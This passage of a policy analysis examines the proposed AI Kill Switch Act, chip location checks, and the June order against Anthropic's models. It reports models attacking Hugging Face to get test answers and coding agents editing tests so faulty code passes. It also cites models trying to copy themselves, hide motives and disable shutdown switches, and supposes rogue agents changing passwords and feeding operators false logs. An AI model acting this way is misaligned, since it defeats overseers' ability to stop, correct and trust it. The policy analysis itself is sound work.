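6. **Who agrees.** The Center has long opposed backdoors in general. China's regulator also warned about tracking, but its government is the target of the export controls and would dislike an effective check as much as a dangerous one. CSET, which makes no chips, considers location checks feasible but thinks that people have paid too little attention to their shortcomings.
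7. **Earlier claims.** In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. That earlier claim was about the need for the control, not its safety, but it is a reason to check Nvidia's account of the benefits.
8. **Who pays.** SIA's interest is plain from its name. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's ties to industry are less obvious, because it grew out of a law firm's cybersecurity practice.

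The Act's supporters have interests too. Some are firms that sell location checks and would gain customers. FDD Action (2026) endorsed the bill because it would make export controls more effective. It is the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China. Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about the risks of advanced AI, provided CSET's founding grant and has also supported the Center for AI Safety, so the two groups' agreement that location checks are feasible is not fully independent. Transformer quoted a Future of Life Institute expert on the keys inside Nvidia's chips and disclosed that its publisher receives money from the institute.

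### Weighing the benefit and ordering the tests

The server estimate allows a rough break-even calculation. If the system cost $12.5 million a year and kept 1% of 140,000 chips out of China, each of those 1,400 chips would cost about $8,900 to stop. If inspections and staff raised the cost tenfold, each would cost about $89,000 to stop, more than the chip's price. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Whether it is worth paying depends on how much harm one more smuggled chip does, and nobody has a good estimate of that harm.

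The case for a trial of timed location checks is fairly strong, since a check that reports a chip's location but cannot stop it limits the damage from a successful attack. The evidence does not yet support a licensing mandate, because an attack or outage could stop chips that people depend on, and nobody has shown how often that would happen.

The June text schedules the most important tests too late. Commerce would have to require a mechanism within a year, but its analysis of new vulnerabilities and its estimate of the cost of large-scale cheating would not be due for two years. Congress could require both in the report due after 210 days. It could also give the work to testers who don't sell chips or location checks, and ask them to try faking the location of real chips and taking control of them through the checking software. If faking a location costs less than a chip is worth, officials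 should rely more on surprise inspections.

CSET recommends starting with a flexible period in which companies try different methods, and having a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds could be part of that trial, but Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News. Nvidia would also be judging its own customers, so regulators would need access to the raw timing data and permission to inspect a random sample of sites.

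## Applying the steps to shutdown orders for AI models

The location checks in the Chip Security Act would not stop a smuggled chip from running. The AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, deals with cases in which officials want an AI system to stop. An objection to requiring companies to keep a shutdown mechanism may not apply to the government's power to order its use.

### What the bill would require

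The main terms of the U.S. House of Representatives bill are as follows.

| Question | Term in the bill |
|---|---|
| Which AI systems? | Those developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Which companies? | Those that offer such a system to others as a hosted service or through a programming interface, and took at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
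| What must they be able to do? | Stop inference (running the trained model), cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
| Who can order a stop? | The secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
| How can a company appeal? | To the secretary within 48 hours and to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
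| What are the fines? | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the section on emergency orders |

The secretary could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of four events would count, provided it happened outside structured testing:

1. Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
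3. The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting hold of its own *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Only the second event requires any harm. Coding agents sometimes cheat, for example by editing a test so that faulty code passes it, and an agent that does this is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one in ten million involves cheating like this. The company would have ten covered incidents a day. It would have to report each within 15 days of learning about it, and any of them could justify an order. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the incident. Klaassen and Frazier complain that lawmakers have left unclear who would trigger a kill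 switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The bill is clear about who could order a shutdown and fairly clear about what would be shut off, but vague about when an order would be justified.

The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, but the subsection on emergency orders does not repeat that duty. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that the bill would "establish" a graduated response, from slowing a system to shutting it down, but the text only requires the secretary to consider requiring one. The list of gentler measures is good, though, and includes disabling a single capability and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

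The revenue test may not work as intended either. If the $500 million has to come from the model itself, a model released in June has no revenue from the previous year, so the law would not cover the newest systems for months. The secretary could settle this when updating the definitions, but clarifying the bill would be safer.

### The incident at Hugging Face

Lieu's office cited two incidents as reasons for the bill. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Semafor, the models were trying to get the answers to a hacking test they were taking. DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill a day after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the breach.

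O'Grady objects that the bill exempts "red-teaming or other structured testing" and therefore excludes the scenario that prompted it. The exemption may be narrower, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a court could decide that an agent inside another company's network has left the test. But the bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and this model was unreleased. Congress could fix both problems by ending the exemption as soon as a system acts outside its test environment and by covering models that companies run only internally.

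### The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic

The second incident was the June order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They were two versions of one model, released on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon found a possible way around these safeguards, and Amazon alerted the government, according to an article on Rep. Sam Liccardo's office website.

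At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, described the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter required a license for exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Others doubted that it applied, because customers use AI models over the internet and the export rules do not control remote access.

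Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company wrote that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow *jailbreak*, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. The trick was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It also supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a transparent process set by Congress in law.

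Anthropic had a commercial interest in this account, because it had lost its best product while preparing to go public. But it made claims that others could check. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Some worked for companies with a stake in the dispute, such as Nvidia, which had agreed to invest in Anthropic.

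Amazon's warning deserves more weight than most because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The warning makes it likely that the bypass existed, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the bypass was, and the government published nothing on that question. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that some observers suspected officials of singling Anthropic out, and that the department could have ended the speculation by explaining the threat.

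Members of Congress could not assess the order either. On 18 June, Lieu and three other representatives from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office (2026). They requested the technical evaluations and asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and what would end the restriction.

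The department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fortune (2026) quoted Lutnick as saying that officials had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

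By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, a worldwide withdrawal was probably a disproportionate way to get one classifier improved. But almost all the public evidence on that point comes from Anthropic.

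Lieu's office says the bill would address the problems in this case, but the secretary probably could not have used it. A jailbreak is something a user does to a model, and nobody had reported any deaths, large losses or resistance to shutdown. The secretary would have had to argue that Fable acted against its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

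The bill would also improve the process by requiring the secretary to explain each order to Congress and by letting the company go directly to an appeals court. But an appeal to the secretary would not suspend the order. A company that filed after 48 hours could wait five more days for a decision, and no response would count as a refusal. Anthropic's models were restricted for 18 days, and the bill does not guarantee a shorter wait.

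### Other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues link to several other American proposals, including Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill by Representative Kean. Only some of the proposals they discuss would let officials order a shutdown.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a kill switch, then revived the idea in an executive order on 18 September 2026, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order calls for experts to consider a shutoff but does not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) lists four advisers, three of them professors, who will also study a proposal to place independent third parties inside AI companies to check their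 safety tests. Such inspectors could also test a shutdown mechanism, so California may end up with better evidence than Congress has.

The British government has rejected calls for an AI kill switch. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centers and AI models in an emergency, Computer Weekly reported. Members of the House of Lords called for similar powers in September (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office replied that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*). Officials argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). This objection about evasion gives no reason to think a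 switch would be dangerous, and it has less force in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

### The case that a switch is dangerous

O'Grady's objection is strongest when it concerns dependence on a widely used model, because an attacker who could stop the model would not need to break into each bank or utility that relies on it. A hostile government could also switch off defenders' AI tools shortly before a cyberattack. Officials ordered June's withdrawal openly and in peacetime, and Axios reported that it still stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies.

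Bambauer and Nguyen's op-ed in the Washington Examiner opens with a different scenario, in which a rogue AI disables air traffic control, attacks the electricity grid and locks out the people in charge by changing the passwords on its own servers. Bambauer and Nguyen call this science fiction and a poor basis for policy. But it raises a serious technical point, since a switch that relies on the same passwords as the model's servers would be useless against an AI that had taken over those servers.

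Critics can argue without contradiction that a shutdown switch would be too weak to stop a rogue AI and still dangerous if hackers gained access to it. A rogue AI would attack the switch to keep itself running, while a hacker who wanted to cause an outage would only have to use it.

Both objections come from sources with industry ties. Microsoft helps steer a coalition at O'Grady's policy center and sells Fable through its cloud service, so the bill would probably cover it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that is often skeptical of regulation, lists the Washington Examiner op-ed as the work of an affiliate. Google, which develops models that the bill would probably cover, has donated to that think tank. Neither article describes an attack that a tester could try.

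The supporters also have a stake in the outcome. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but that poll came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. ControlAI endorsed the American bill and its founder backed Sobel's British amendment, so the two proposals are not independent evidence of demand.

Anthropic's position is harder to interpret. Its co-founder Jack Clark floated mandatory kill switches in September, according to *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026). Support from a company that a rule would bind is usually informative, but Anthropic's is less so because it had already shown that it could withdraw a model within hours. The rule would be easy for it to follow, and a predictable legal process would suit it better than another surprise order.

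### Testing the comparison with Clipper

With the Clipper chip, outsiders would have held the keys, and a stolen set would have exposed private calls without anybody noticing. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to control a service it already runs. The company's own staff would carry out the shutdown, and the bill gives the government no key, password or button. A successful attack would make the service unavailable, which customers would notice at once.

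The comparison therefore fails as evidence about the danger. O'Grady admits that the comparison has limits but still treats both cases as raising the same issue, because each control adds a point of failure. Whether the bill adds a point of failure depends on what companies have already built.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Anthropic announced the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos the same day the order arrived. Michael Vermeer, a RAND Corporation scientist, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build, since "you literally unplug a cable." Any company that runs a model on its own servers can stop it, and a criminal who steals the right credentials may be able to as well.

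OpenAI's central system is a possible single point of compromise, but OpenAI built it without being required to. Any danger a law added would come from changing that system, such as by making its trigger weaker or sharing it more widely. OpenAI's figure covers only its control over its own jobs. It does not show how quickly the company could stop a model that customers reach through other companies' clouds, and outsiders have not tested it against an agent that resists.

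A better historical comparison is the Texas car dealership, where one employee's password gave access to all 1,100 cars. For an AI company, the relevant question is how many people could each stop the service alone. The bill does not address this. It requires neither approval by two people for a full shutdown nor a record that the person giving the command cannot alter.

The bill also creates a new risk, because someone who could convincingly forge a shutdown order might get a model switched off without hacking the company. A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $20 million a day, while the smallest covered company, with revenue of $500 million a year, takes in about $1.4 million a day. Its staff would have strong reasons to obey an order before checking it. The bill does not explain how a company should check that an order is genuine. Requiring companies to confirm orders through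 a second channel agreed in advance, with a named official at each end, would cost almost nothing.

Shutdown orders also pose a smaller risk to confidentiality. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its *telemetry*, the records of what the system did. Those records could include customers' conversations, and the government could use them to check that the company had complied. The bill exempts companies' submissions from public disclosure but sets no limit on how long the government may keep them.

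### The case that a switch is too weak

Many experts worry more that a stop order would not work. Semafor reports that AI models have been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable the shutdown switch. Vermeer thinks local measures are enough for the incidents so far, but calls stopping an AI system worldwide "an almost impossible thing to do".

Feldgoise and colleagues explain why one switch cannot suit every incident. They distinguish the levels at which someone could intervene, from the power supply and chips up to the network and the software through which a model acts. A different organization may control the intervention at each level. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, its provider can block the criminal's internet address or account. If an agent has escaped without its provider's knowledge, several organizations may have to act together. Before giving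 an order, officials would need to know the source of the incident, the least disruptive action that would end it, who controls that action and how to verify the result.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses as a six-rung ladder with electricity at the top. The rungs can be compared with the bill.

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail | Does the bill cover it? |
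|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity | No duty to monitor, only to report |
| Disconnect the system and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about | Partly |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines | Yes, for the company's own service |
| Shut down the data center | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | Only if a covered company runs it |
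| Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies | One missed connection is enough | No |
| Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running | No |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power quickly. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. If a company refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court, with cutting grid power as a weak last resort. They also criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

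The main example shows a gap in the bill. A developer licenses a model to a mid-sized firm, which adapts it for hacking and runs it in a rented data center. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the adapted agent, and the firm may earn far less than $500 million. An order under the bill might therefore reach only a company that cannot stop the agent. Rep. Ted Lieu has also acknowledged that the bill would not affect *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, calling them "a difficult problem", according to his office.

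These objections reduce the benefit of the control without adding to its danger. The control still has some benefit, because a company may be able to stop a model but choose not to. Vermeer told Hall that a shutdown has competitive and operational costs, so companies have little incentive to use a switch even if it is trivial to build. A government order could require a shutdown in such a case.

### What to amend and what to reject

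The value of the power to order a stop depends on how often officials would use it well. Suppose a mistaken or forged order costs the public $1 billion, and a justified one prevents $10 billion of harm that the company would have allowed. The power breaks even at one justified order for every ten bad ones. If customers can switch to a backup, cutting the cost of a bad order to $100 million, it breaks even at one for every hundred. These figures are invented, but they suggest that Congress could reduce the risk most cheaply by making sure customers have a backup.

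Backups come first, because O'Grady's concern about power grids and water systems is sound wherever an operator has no alternative to one model. The secretary should therefore have to consider critical infrastructure before issuing each order, as well as when writing the rules. Operators of essential services could be required to show in advance that they can run without the model or on an earlier version. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale when it sends requests blocked by Fable's classifiers to an older model.

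An expiry date would limit the damage from a mistaken order. If orders lapsed after, say, three days unless the secretary renewed them with written reasons, a company would not have to wait for a court to end a shutdown that nobody could justify. A longer order could require a judge's approval. Congress could also allow orders that cut off all users only when there is serious harm or a credible risk of it, while leaving officials free to require smaller steps after smaller incidents. That would answer much of O'Grady's complaint that CISA would have too much discretion. O'Grady also objects to the scope, arguing that revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. That is a reason to amend the definitions, because a small company's agent could be more dangerous than a large company's.

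The bill provides for an audit after an order, but companies should also test their shutdown switches beforehand, so that they do not discover in an emergency that a switch depends on a password the AI has changed. Regular drills in which testers try to trigger the switch without permission and to prevent it from working would address both O'Grady's objection and Bambauer and Nguyen's. The switch should also be independent of the system it stops, as in a chemical plant. A separate bipartisan proposal, which DW describes, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models, and the auditors could run the drills.

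Some designs should be rejected. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research center at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-center chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop working without it. This might shut down a rogue AI that its developer could not. But a fault or an attack at the office sending the messages could stop every chip within a minute, including those in hospitals and banks. The same objection applies to any remote trigger the government controls. The bill requires neither design, but it leaves the technical rules to the secretary, so Congress should forbid both in the bill itself.

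O'Grady's remaining objection is that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents if Washington can have them switched off. The commercial and diplomatic damage may be large. But foreign customers lost Fable in June without any such law, so rejecting the bill would not remove their reason for concern. They would have more reason for confidence if the bill also barred the Commerce Department from using export controls to shut down a model for everyone.
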